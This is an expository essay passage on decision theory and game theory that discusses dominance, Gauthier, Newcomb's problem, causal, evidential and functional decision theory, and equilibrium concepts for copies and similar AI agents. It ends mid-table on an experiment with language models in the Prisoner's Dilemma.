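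This makes the best-response standard look very weak, since it allows any choice that some belief supports, however odd the belief. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, John Harsanyi objected that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that even when players don't expect full rationality, game theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

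Harsanyi is right if the players have that information, but often they do not. The experts who played the Traveler's Dilemma had better grounds than most to expect rational opponents, yet claiming 2, as common belief in rationality requires, did badly against them. Kadane and Larkey's position fits this result better, although it means that passing the best-response test is not evidence that a player understands its opponents.

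Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought the standard was too demanding. Finding the best option takes information, time and computation that real agents often lack. In the 1950s he proposed that they *satisfice* instead, meaning that they decide what would be good enough, look at options one by one and take the first that reaches that level. A satisficer can easily choose a dominated strategy. In the three-action game, a player that counts a payoff of 1 as good enough and looks at C first will choose C, even though a coin toss between A and B strictly dominates it.

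An outside observer could describe a satisficer as maximizing, since searching takes time and computation, and stopping early may be best once these are counted. But this description doesn't give the agent a usable procedure, because working out when to stop is another optimization problem. That problem is often harder than the original one, and solving it also takes time and computation.

Simon's objection is much weaker in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player needs only two comparisons to see that defecting is better. But a short dominance argument can still be hard to find, as it was for most of the students in the two-player guessing game.

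### Payoffs that only record choices

Binmore's argument is meant to make the debate about the Prisoner's Dilemma unnecessary. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes it at length and then criticizes it. In the terms used here, it runs as follows:

1. Ask what Row would do if it knew that Column had cooperated. If Row would defect, write a larger payoff for defecting than for cooperating in that column.
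2. Ask what Row would do if it knew that Column had defected. If Row would again defect, write a larger payoff for defecting in that column too.
3. Row's choice evidently does not depend on what it knows about Column. If Row is consistent, it will therefore defect whatever it guesses Column will do.

Binmore holds that defecting has a higher payoff for Row because Row would defect, and that it is a mistake to explain the defection by the payoff. It follows that if the players cooperate, the payoff table was wrong and they were never in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

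Lehtinen agrees that rational players will defect and that payoffs should include everything that motivates them, but denies that definitions alone can show that rational players will defect. The first two steps concern choices that Row never faces in the game, where Row has to act without knowing what Column has done. If such hypothetical choices counted, we could equally well ask Row to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and Row would pick mutual cooperation.

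Some preferences cannot be revealed by choices even in principle. In an example Lehtinen borrows from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who can then accept or refuse. Darcy's preference between being accepted and being refused is part of the game, but his choices cannot reveal it because only Elizabeth can choose between those outcomes.

The third step also relies on the sure-thing principle, and people can fail to take that step. Many students in Shafir and Tversky's experiment defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they did not know it. By Binmore's own method, their defections show that they had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore could call them inconsistent, but he would then have to defend the standard of consistency he is applying. He could instead say that their payoffs must have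 been different, but then no behaviour could violate the dominance standard.

A standard that nobody can violate cannot help a player decide whether to defect, because whatever they choose will turn out to have had the higher payoff. Binmore is untroubled by the charge of tautology, and asks in *Rational Decisions* what could be better for someone who wants "an uncontroversial framework". That is reasonable if the aim is to describe behaviour that is already consistent, but it does not show that a cooperator has made a mistake.

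The standards can still usefully test a choice if the payoffs come from somewhere other than that choice. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Binmore himself demands this of economists who explain cooperation in experiments by giving people unselfish payoffs. He notes that payoffs with enough adjustable parameters can be fitted to any behaviour, so fitting them is worthwhile only if they also predict what people do in new situations, and he doubts that they do. Somewhat more than half of people cooperate in their first Prisoner's Dilemma, but in many related experiments where people could contribute to a shared fund, about 90% ended up contributing nothing. Payoffs fitted to people's first games would not have predicted how the same people played later.

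### Can a disposition make a dominated choice rational?

All three arguments assume that rationality should be judged one act at a time. The philosopher David Gauthier rejected that assumption. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two kinds of people. *Straightforward maximizers* always choose whatever is best for themselves at the time. *Constrained maximizers* cooperate with those they take to be constrained maximizers too, and defect against everyone else. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarizes Gauthier as arguing that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it brings the highest utility one can get in practice, and that it is rational to act on the disposition once one has it. On this view, two constrained maximizers in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both cooperate, and neither would be irrational, even though cooperating is a strictly dominated strategy.

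The disposition pays only if others can detect it. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, though not always, tell what they are disposed to do. Suppose that a share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximizer, it is fooled into cooperating with probability *q*. With the payoffs used here, the averages are:

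- **Constrained maximizer:** *r*(1 + *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)
- **Straightforward maximizer:** *r*(1 + 2*q*) + (1 − *r*)

The constrained maximizer does better if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they have to recognize each other more than three times as often as they are fooled. If only a tenth are, the ratio has to be above eleven.

Binmore thinks people's dispositions are nowhere near so easy to read. In *Why do people cooperate?*, he uses the name "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" for the idea that they are, and remarks that any newspaper contains plenty of accounts of successful deceit. His objection depends on facts about people, and might not hold for agents that others can inspect.

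The standard philosophical reply applies no matter how well the players can read each other. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition, but denies that it must then be rational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One starts threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Acquiring the disposition was a sensible gamble, but it would be absurd to call it rational to ignore this threat and die over a coconut.

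Gauthier at first accepted that conclusion, but later held that you need not follow a disposition once you know it has made your life worse. Parfit answers with a version of the case in which the disposition to ignore threats has already saved the person's life, so it has been worth having overall, but acting on it now will kill him. The natural reply is that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is still beneficial. But this undermines the case for keeping agreements. Being trustworthy benefits you while people are deciding whether to make an agreement with you. Once it is time to keep the agreement, if you could break it secretly, you would do better without the disposition.

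Parfit's reply seems right about single acts, but it doesn't refute Gauthier's calculation. Choosing a disposition that others can see is a move in a larger game, and becoming a constrained maximizer can be a best response in that game. With an artificial agent, a developer may choose the disposition and leave the program to act on it. Parfit would say that the developer chose well but that the program's act is still not the best one available, even if the program could not have done anything else. In his view, that inability may excuse the act but cannot make it rational.

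### What the standards take for granted

The case for the two standards rests on four premises, each of which can fail for artificial agents:

- **The payoffs are complete.** They include everything the player cares about. If guilt at exploiting a cooperator cost Row 2, its payoff for defecting alone would fall from 3 to 1, and defecting would no longer dominate. For an AI system, there is the further problem of whose payoffs to count.
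- **The player's choice is independent of the others' choices.** Row compares 3 with 2 and 1 with 0 because it holds Column's choice fixed. If Column were certain to choose the same as Row, the only possible results would be 2 each and 1 each.
- **Players cannot inspect each other or bind themselves.** If Row could see how Column was going to decide, or commit itself to cooperating on condition that Column did, it would have strategies that the table leaves out.
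- **The player can work out what is best.** In the Prisoner's Dilemma this takes two comparisons. In a larger game, it may take more computation than the player can do.

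## Is it irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself?

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma run the same program, and each knows this. They receive the same description of the game and cannot communicate. If the program is deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output, then either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Neither can get 3 or 0. Yet the payoff table is unchanged, so defecting still strictly dominates cooperating.

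Philosophers call this the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, or replicas. The "twins" are copies of one agent, not ordinary siblings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that real twins cooperate with each other more than strangers do, but nobody seems to think the reasoning below is why.

### Two arguments about the copy

The argument for cooperating is:

1. My copy will choose whatever I choose.
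2. So if I cooperate I will get 2, and if I defect I will get 1.
3. I should choose the option that leads me to expect the higher payoff, given that I choose it.
4. So I should cooperate.

The argument for defecting is:

1. Nothing I do now affects what my copy does.
2. Whatever my copy does, I get 1 more by defecting than by cooperating.
3. If one option is better in every case, and my choice has no effect on which case is the actual one, I should take that option.
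4. So I should defect.

Both sides can accept premises 1 and 2 of each argument. They disagree about premise 3, because they disagree about what reasoning by cases requires. Such reasoning fails if the cases depend on the choice, as with the student who went to the cinema instead of studying for her exam. This dependence can be causal or probabilistic. My copy's choice is *causally independent* of mine if nothing I do affects it. It is *probabilistically independent* of mine if learning what I chose would not change how likely I think it is that my copy cooperates. The student's exam result depends on her studying in both senses, so her mistake doesn't show which sense matters. My copy's choice is causally independent of mine but not probabilistically independent, since learning my own choice tells me exactly what the copy will do.

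We can also divide up the cases differently, by asking whether the two choices match:

| | Copy chooses the same | Copy chooses differently |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **I defect** | 1 | 3 |

Now neither option dominates. If I think a match is equally likely whichever option I take, these cases are probabilistically independent of my choice. They still depend on it causally, because once the copy's choice is settled, mine determines whether the two match. So someone who requires only causal independence will use the original table and defect, while someone who requires probabilistic independence will reject that table and may use this one, where the better choice depends on how likely a match is.

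### The calculation

Causal decision theory, the view that an act should be judged by what it would bring about, supports defecting. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one should expect on learning that one has chosen it, can support cooperating. Let *p* be the probability that the two choices match, whichever option the player takes. For an evidential reasoner, the expected payoffs are:

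- **Cooperating:** *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 2*p*
- **Defecting:** *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3 = 3 − 2*p*

Cooperating is better if *p* is greater than 3/4. A causal reasoner instead uses the same probability that the copy cooperates for both options, as in the earlier calculation for this game, so defecting always comes out better by 1, even if the reasoner is certain that the choices will match.

| Probability of a match | Cooperating (evidential) | Defecting (evidential) | Evidential reasoner | Causal reasoner |
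|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | Defects | Defects |
| 3/4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either | Defects |
| 4/5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Cooperates | Defects |

If the players' choices are unrelated, *p* is 1/2 and the two theories agree. So evidential decision theory doesn't conflict with the dominance standard in an ordinary game between strangers, or even between players who are only slightly alike.

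### Newcomb's problem

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A player may take both a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, or only the opaque box. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time. If we treat the dollars as payoffs, an evidential reasoner values taking only the opaque box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. But taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, so it is the dominant choice.

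The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. He changes the prizes so that a defector takes a visible $1,000, while a cooperator declines it and thereby gives the other player $1,000,000. Each player can then take $1,000 and may also get $1,000,000, but nothing they do affects whether they get the larger sum. The same is true in Newcomb's problem. The only apparent difference is that the $1,000,000 depends on a prediction in Newcomb's problem and on the other player's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

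Lewis removes this difference. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the player cannot influence it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on some process that *could* predict the player's choice. One such process is to put a replica of the player in the same situation and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer. It could also be another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner, though usually a poor replica. So the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each player.

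Even a poor replica may be enough to make the two theories disagree. Lewis calculates that they disagree when the probability of a match is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If the payoffs are measured in dollars, this threshold is only 50.05%. In the payoff table used here, a player gains 1 by defecting and 2 from the other's cooperation, so *r* is 1/2 and the threshold is again 3/4.

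Lewis would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and would defect in the prisoner's dilemma however alike the players were. He thinks his own choice has no effect on whether the other player defects. Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis doesn't give his own points enough weight. On Leslie's account, if someone is my exact double, my throwing a stone guarantees that he throws one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and says that, although it isn't true causation, it is just as good for getting things done. A causal theorist can reply that the guarantee doesn't let me change what my double does. If he is going to defect, so am I, but I would still do worse by cooperating.

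Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, argue that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ in important ways. But the arguments about an exact copy don't depend on the two puzzles being identical, since they can be stated without a predictor.

### Are all rational players copies of each other?

If another person can serve as a replica, perhaps any two rational people are alike enough to cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for this in a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). He compares the players to two schoolchildren in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13 and, if they reason correctly, both get 39. Likewise, if reason alone determines what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma, all rational players will do the same thing. Each does better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects, so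 each should cooperate. Hofstadter calls players *superrational* if they reason this way and count on each other to do so.

He denies that this involves any belief in magic. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 will change her mind about what the other child has written, without thinking that the other child's answer has changed. Superrational players also gain nothing by randomizing. If both cooperate with probability *c*, using separate random draws, each gets 1 + *c* on average with the payoffs used here, so they do best by always cooperating (*c* = 1).

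Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. If everyone had cooperated, each would have won $57. Instead, fourteen defected and won $43 each, while six cooperated and won $15 each. Even among the cooperators, one had tossed a coin and another didn't want to go on record as a defector. Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed how rational all the players were. As it was, the friends were plainly not copies of each other in the way his argument requires.

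Binmore calls this kind of argument the "fallacy of the twins". It assumes that Bob will do whatever Alice does. But Bob is supposed to be rational, so he would not follow Alice if she took the irrational one of their two options. The claim that rational players choose alike implies only that Bob will do whatever is rational, and what is rational is the question at issue.

Hofstadter's best reply is that Alice doesn't yet know what reason will lead her to conclude, so she can compare the two possible conclusions and ask which she would rather everyone reached. The schoolgirl also knows before she divides that the other child will get the same answer, but she finds 39 by dividing, not by asking which answer she would like everyone to write. The match follows from the arithmetic, whereas Hofstadter uses the match to find the answer, so the analogy doesn't support the step that matters most.

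Binmore's objection is much weaker against an exact copy, which would repeat a player's mistakes as well as its good reasoning. As Lewis notes, players can also be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. Binmore also argues that if the players' choices are correlated at all, they aren't choosing independently and so aren't playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. He accepts that the twins argument would be correct for genetically identical twins if the question were which inherited behaviour best promotes fitness, but says that this would be a one-player game.

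The claim that two copies are not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma only classifies their situation, and an agent facing its copy still has to decide what to do. The claim also gives less support to defecting than the word "fallacy" suggests. If it is correct, a tester who sees the copies cooperate has not caught either of them choosing a dominated strategy.

### Why do causal reasoners end up with less?

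Two copies of a causal reasoner get 1 each, while two copies of an evidential reasoner get 2 each. In Newcomb's problem, too, people who take one box usually leave with far more money. Yudkowsky and Soares think this counts heavily against causal decision theory. They say it would be strange if parents who wanted their daughter to do well had to hide the textbooks that taught the correct theory.

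Causal theorists answer that such problems reward irrationality. The causal reasoner got 1, but would have got 0 by cooperating, because its copy defected. The evidential reasoner got 2, but would have got 3 by defecting, because its copy cooperated. On this view, each should be judged by what it did with the opportunities it had, and only the causal reasoner made the most of them. The two also faced different opponents. If both faced the same opponent, with its choice fixed, the causal reasoner would always score 1 more.

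A suitable predictor can also make any decision rule look good. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that rewards people for always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. They reply that this predictor rewards a way of making decisions, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. They call a problem "fair" if its outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, but admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. One of their own examples shows the difficulty. Suppose I keep a copy of a particular agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. That agent always loses, even though I respond only to actions.

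The argument from results is more persuasive about which disposition to have. A causal reasoner that could bind itself before being copied would bind itself to cooperate with its copies, because that decision would affect what all of them did. Some causal theorists accept that an agent can be right to bind itself in advance and also right to defect if it hasn't done so. This resembles Parfit's reply to Gauthier that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that leads to irrational acts.

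Software developers can often make this kind of commitment for their programs. Suppose a developer knows that the same program will play on both sides, and wants each copy to get as much as possible. Each copy gets 2 if the program cooperates with its copies and 1 if it defects, so even causal decision theory says the developer should write a program that cooperates.

### The case for evidential decision theory, and its cost

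The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends evidential decision theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), arguing against giving causal beliefs a special role in rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem for causal reasoners and credit Ahmed with raising similar concerns. In it, Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. Death can predict perfectly whether the man will stay or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. For $1, the man can buy a random coin that Death cannot predict and use it to choose a city. He values survival at $1,000,000, and the coin would give him a 50% chance of surviving.

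A causal reasoner turns down the coin. He knows that Death will find him if he decides for himself, but he treats Death's location as fixed when he compares the two cities. The city where he thinks Death is less likely to be therefore seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival, so the coin seems to add nothing.

The dominance standard leads to the same bad choice. For any fixed location of Death, a free coin that Death *can* predict yields the same average as the unpredictable one and saves the dollar. Using the free coin therefore strictly dominates buying the unpredictable one, even though it leads to certain death. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also present a case in which they consider the optimal act causally dominated.

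The best reply to Ahmed is that evidential decision theory gives bad advice in other cases, because it treats every correlation as a reason to act. In one example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. An evidential reasoner may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though refusing does nothing to prevent cancer. Defenders of the theory reply that once people notice their craving for a cigarette, smoking gives them no further evidence about the lesion. But the same defence can lead an evidential reasoner to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Similarly, a player who already knows its own inclinations might learn nothing more about its copy by cooperating.

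The defence also doesn't help in a blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. If she gets the letter and reasons evidentially, she pays, because paying would be proof that the house has no termites. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites, so a causal reasoner keeps the money.

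### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory to cooperate with a copy without paying the blackmailer or worrying about the lesion. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two working calculators adding 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even on opposite sides of the world. Likewise, two copies that compute the same decision function will make the same choice, so when the agent considers cooperating, it supposes that its copy cooperates too. The lesion and the termites don't depend on the function's output, so the agent holds them fixed, as a causal reasoner would.

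An agent following functional decision theory defects against a causal reasoner, whose choice comes from a different function. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also considers players whose decisions are only 80% correlated. An agent that cooperates supposes that the other player cooperates with probability 0.8. With the payoffs used here, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting 1.4, the same as for an evidential reasoner.

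It is unclear how to suppose that the function has a different output. If it returns "defect" for this game, then its returning "cooperate" is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 adding up to something other than 7336. Philosophers have no satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow from an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory, but reply that people manage such reasoning in practice, as when mathematicians explore what would follow from a claim that may turn out to be contradictory.

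The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) raises two further objections in *A critique of functional decision theory*. He argues that the theory is deeply indeterminate, which is a serious problem if an agent has to decide whether a slightly different program counts as computing the same function. He also argues that it violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a basic principle that requires an agent to choose the best option when it knows exactly what each will bring. For example, if Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the player sees that both are full, the theory still requires the player to leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence, and point out that people who would take the $1,000 will almost always find the other box empty.

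### Copies in software

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that it matters for artificial agents which theory is right about exact copies, because people routinely copy software. Few people will ever meet an exact copy of themselves, but different people might use copies of the same agent to act for them, and those agents might then have to deal with each other. Two agents may also be near-copies because developers trained them with the same learning algorithm on similar data.

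Conitzer and Oesterheld leave open which decision theory is correct. They complain that philosophers have written little about how to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory, or how a learning agent could come to cooperate with its copy. Depending on the learning method, an agent can behave more like a causal reasoner or more like an evidential one.

They also point out that a copied agent may not know which copy it is, which can give even a causal reasoner a reason to cooperate. Suppose one player can give a second player $10, which is tripled to $30, and the second then decides how much to return. If the first player may have simulated the second beforehand, the second cannot tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, returning money will cause the first player to give the $10 in the real game. This reason doesn't apply in the Prisoner's Dilemma described above, where neither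 copy's choice affects the other's. It matters when programs can run or read each other's code.

Sharing a program isn't enough for the evidential argument either. Two copies of a language model may have different instructions from their users, and they usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose that each copy cooperates 90% of the time, with separate random draws. Their choices will match 82% of the time, which is above the 3/4 threshold, but the calculation of that threshold assumed that a match was equally likely whichever option a player took. These copies have a 90% chance of a match if they cooperate and only a 10% chance if they defect. Lewis's formula uses the average of the two, 50%, which is the same as for strangers. A tester therefore cannot tell from a high rate of agreement alone whether one copy's choice is evidence about the other's.

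## What standard fits agents that know they reason alike?

An evidential reasoner's expectations about its copy depend on which option it is considering, so it has no single belief to best-respond to. The earlier calculation for such a reasoner assumed a probability that the two choices match. But if both players reason this way, each is forming expectations about a player who is forming expectations about it. Nash equilibrium defines when choices and expectations are consistent for players who treat their choices as independent, so players who know they reason alike need a different condition.

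There are three main proposals. A philosopher devised one to show that cooperation can be rational, and computer scientists devised another to describe what language models do. A group based mostly at Google proposed the third and defends it on both grounds. The two grounds are separate, since a condition can describe how some agents choose without being a standard for how they should choose.

### Dependency equilibria

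According to standard theory, rational players will defect even in a long series of Prisoner's Dilemmas if they know when the series will end. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, took this to refute the underlying theory of rationality and concluded that the one-shot game needed rethinking. In his replacement for Nash equilibrium, each player's choice can be evidence about the other's, although neither choice causes the other.

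The definition starts from a probability for every pair of strategies. Let *p*(*t* | *s*) be the probability that the other player uses *t*, given that this player uses *s*. The probabilities form a *dependency equilibrium* if, for every *s* that the player might use and every alternative *s′*,

Σ *p*(*t* | *s*) × *u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ Σ *p*(*t* | *s′*) × *u*(*s′*, *t*),

where each sum runs over every *t*, and if the same is true for the other player. In a Nash equilibrium, both sides of the inequality would use the same *p*(*t*).

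An older concept, Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, also allows choices to depend on each other. A mediator picks a pair of strategies at random and privately tells each player its own part. The result is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by disobeying, assuming that a player who considers disobeying keeps the belief about the other's choice that it formed on hearing its instruction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player told to cooperate would always gain 1 by defecting instead, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. In *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper with the same main title, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus explain that the test for a correlated equilibrium is whether a player would gain by breaking the dependence between the choices, while in a dependency equilibrium a player's options are compared with that dependence in place.

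Spohn's own example uses the same payoffs as the table in this report. One of the dependency equilibria he finds has these probabilities:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Row defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If Row cooperates, Column cooperates with probability 3/4, so Row's expected payoff is 1.5. If Row defects, Column cooperates with probability 1/4, and Row's expected payoff is again 1.5. This agrees with the earlier result that an evidential reasoner is indifferent when the chance of a match is 3/4.

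Mutual cooperation with certainty is also a dependency equilibrium, but the definition has to be extended to cover it. If neither player ever defects, the probability of the other player's action given that one defects is undefined. Spohn therefore treats certainty as the limit of a series of cases in which every strategy has a positive probability, but the probability of defection shrinks toward zero. If the rare defections tend to happen together, a player who defects should expect a payoff of about 1, which is less than the 2 from cooperating.

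The same device makes the concept very permissive. Spohn proves that any pair of pure strategies is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. Every Nash equilibrium also qualifies, so mutual defection is still a dependency equilibrium. Matching pennies even has a dependency equilibrium in which the coins always match, so Bob, who wins only if they differ, always loses. He has no reason to switch, because he expects Ann's coin to match whichever side he picks. The definition requires the players' expectations to be consistent with their choices, but does not specify which expectations they should have.

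Spohn himself set the idea aside for more than twenty years because choices that depend on each other seemed to cause each other in a loop. His answer is that the choices may have a common cause. Spohn and colleagues point out that the two prisoners in the original story had a long criminal career together, so they had plenty of time to influence each other's thinking before the police separated them.

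This explains how the choices could be correlated, but not why a player should treat the correlation as a reason to cooperate. In the smoking example, the lesion is also a common cause, and it gives nobody a good reason to quit. Spohn adds that players are free to break the link between their choices, in which case they defect. A causal theorist will reply that they should do this, so the normative case for dependency equilibria still depends on the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

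### Similarity as a number

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, put the dependence into a single number. Their condition applies to symmetric games, in which every player has the same options and payoffs. Suppose that both players are using strategy *s*, and one considers switching to *s′*. The similarity *b* is the probability, in that player's eyes, that the other would switch along with it. Otherwise the other stays with *s*. Both using *s* is a *similarity equilibrium* if, for every *s′*,

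*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s′*, *b s′* + (1 − *b*) *s*).

The last term means that the other player uses *s′* with probability *b* and *s* with probability 1 − *b*. With more players, each other player has its own probability of switching.

If *b* is 0, the condition becomes *u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s′*, *s*). Nobody gains by switching alone, so everyone using *s* is a Nash equilibrium. If *b* is 1, as it is for exact copies, the condition becomes *u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s′*, *s′*), so the players must reach the best symmetric outcome, the best one available when everyone uses the same strategy. For two players with a similarity just below 1, Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium falls short of that outcome by at most 1 − *b* times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game.

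In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two comparisons locate the change from defecting to cooperating:

- **Both cooperate.** Each gets 2. A player who switches to defecting gets 1 if the other switches too and 3 if not, which averages 3 − 2*b*. Cooperation is stable if *b* is at least 1/2.
- **Both defect.** Each gets 1. A player who switches to cooperating gets 2 if the other switches too and 0 if not, which averages 2*b*. Defection is stable if *b* is at most 1/2.

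Above 1/2, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium.

The evidential reasoner's threshold was 3/4, not 1/2, because it applies to a different quantity, the probability that the two choices *match*. A player who would not switch along with me may still match me. Suppose we are both set to defect and *b* is 1/2. We certainly match if I keep defecting and match half the time if I switch to cooperating, for an average of 3/4.

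Both thresholds describe the same amount of dependence. Cooperating costs me 1 and the other player's cooperation is worth 2 to me, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if it raises the probability that the other cooperates by more than 1/2. If we match with probability 3/4 whatever I do, the other cooperates with probability 3/4 when I cooperate and 1/4 when I defect, a rise of exactly 1/2. A similarity of 1/2 gives the same rise. The earlier pair of copies with separate random draws usually match, but one copy's choice doesn't change the probability that the other cooperates.

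The threshold falls when cooperation benefits the other player more. If each player gains 5 instead of 2 from the other's cooperation, and still loses 1 by cooperating, a similarity above 1/5 is enough. The condition can also rule out some Nash equilibria. In HiLo, a similarity above 1/2 rules out the equilibrium in which Ann and Bob get only 1 each.

Unlike Nash equilibria, similarity equilibria do not always exist. In the Traveler's Dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, if both travellers claim 2, one who considers switching to 5 expects 5*b*, which is more than 2 if *b* is above 2/5. If both claim 5, one who considers undercutting with 4 expects 4*b* + 6(1 − *b*), which is more than 5 if *b* is below 1/2. Undercutting also raises the expected payoff when both claim 3 or both claim 4, if *b* is below 1/2. So if *b* is between 2/5 and 1/2, no claim is stable, and Kundu and colleagues prove that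 no mixture of claims is stable either. They also construct a relative of rock-paper-scissors that has no similarity equilibrium for any value of *b* strictly between 0 and 1.

Sometimes no choice meets the standard that Kundu and colleagues propose, so it is a poor guide for a player. But they offer it mainly as a description. They doubt they can settle whether an ideally rational agent would follow it, and they accept that a causal reasoner who sees the similarity as mere correlation will defect at every value of *b*.

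### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that would work out how similar they are to others, rather than being given a similarity score.

An ordinary Bayesian agent considers various environments it might be in and predicts what it will observe after each action, but it does not predict its own choice. An *embedded* agent considers whole universes that contain the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its actions can then be evidence about the other agents in that universe.

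Suppose an agent knows that it and its opponent run the same program, but not which of two programs that is. One program cooperates 90% of the time and the other 10%, with separate random draws for each player, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. If it cooperates, it is probably running the cooperative program, so it should expect its opponent to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, that probability is 0.18. With the usual payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.64 and defecting 1.36. But if the agent knew that both players ran the cooperative program, its opponent would cooperate with probability 0.9 either way, and defecting would have an expected payoff higher by 1. So this reasoning supports cooperation only while the agent is unsure which program it runs.

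Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibria for such agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's behaviour is best given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. An *embedded equilibrium* takes the agents' true similarities into account. They prove that embedded agents come to play something close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if each initially gives positive probability to the universe it is in.

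That proviso is hard to meet because the universe contains other agents who are predicting this one. If we add Bob's strategy to the possibilities Ann considers, her best strategy may change to one that Bob has not considered. If we then add her new strategy to the possibilities Bob considers, his best strategy may change too, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a mathematical construction that lets each agent consistently consider universes containing others like itself. The construction favours universes with short descriptions. Two similar agents can be described more briefly than two unrelated ones, so these agents expect others to be somewhat similar to them from the start.

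The guarantee covers only predictions about what happens. Two agents that always cooperate never find out what one would have done if the other had defected, so each could keep overestimating their similarity indefinitely. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to prove that agents reach an embedded equilibrium, in which the similarities are real.

They also make the normative claim that evidential reasoning is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. They are right that such an agent should not assume its choice is independent of everyone else's. But a causal theorist can accept this as a point about prediction without accepting it as a rule for choosing.

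### What language models do with a similarity score

The similarity condition can be tested as a description of how agents behave. Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here and told them to maximise their own points. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, that this referred to how the two reason when facing the same strategic problem, and that the other agent saw the same information. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They sampled each decision 10 times, and the model could choose a mixed strategy each time.

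| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises gradually from never to always |
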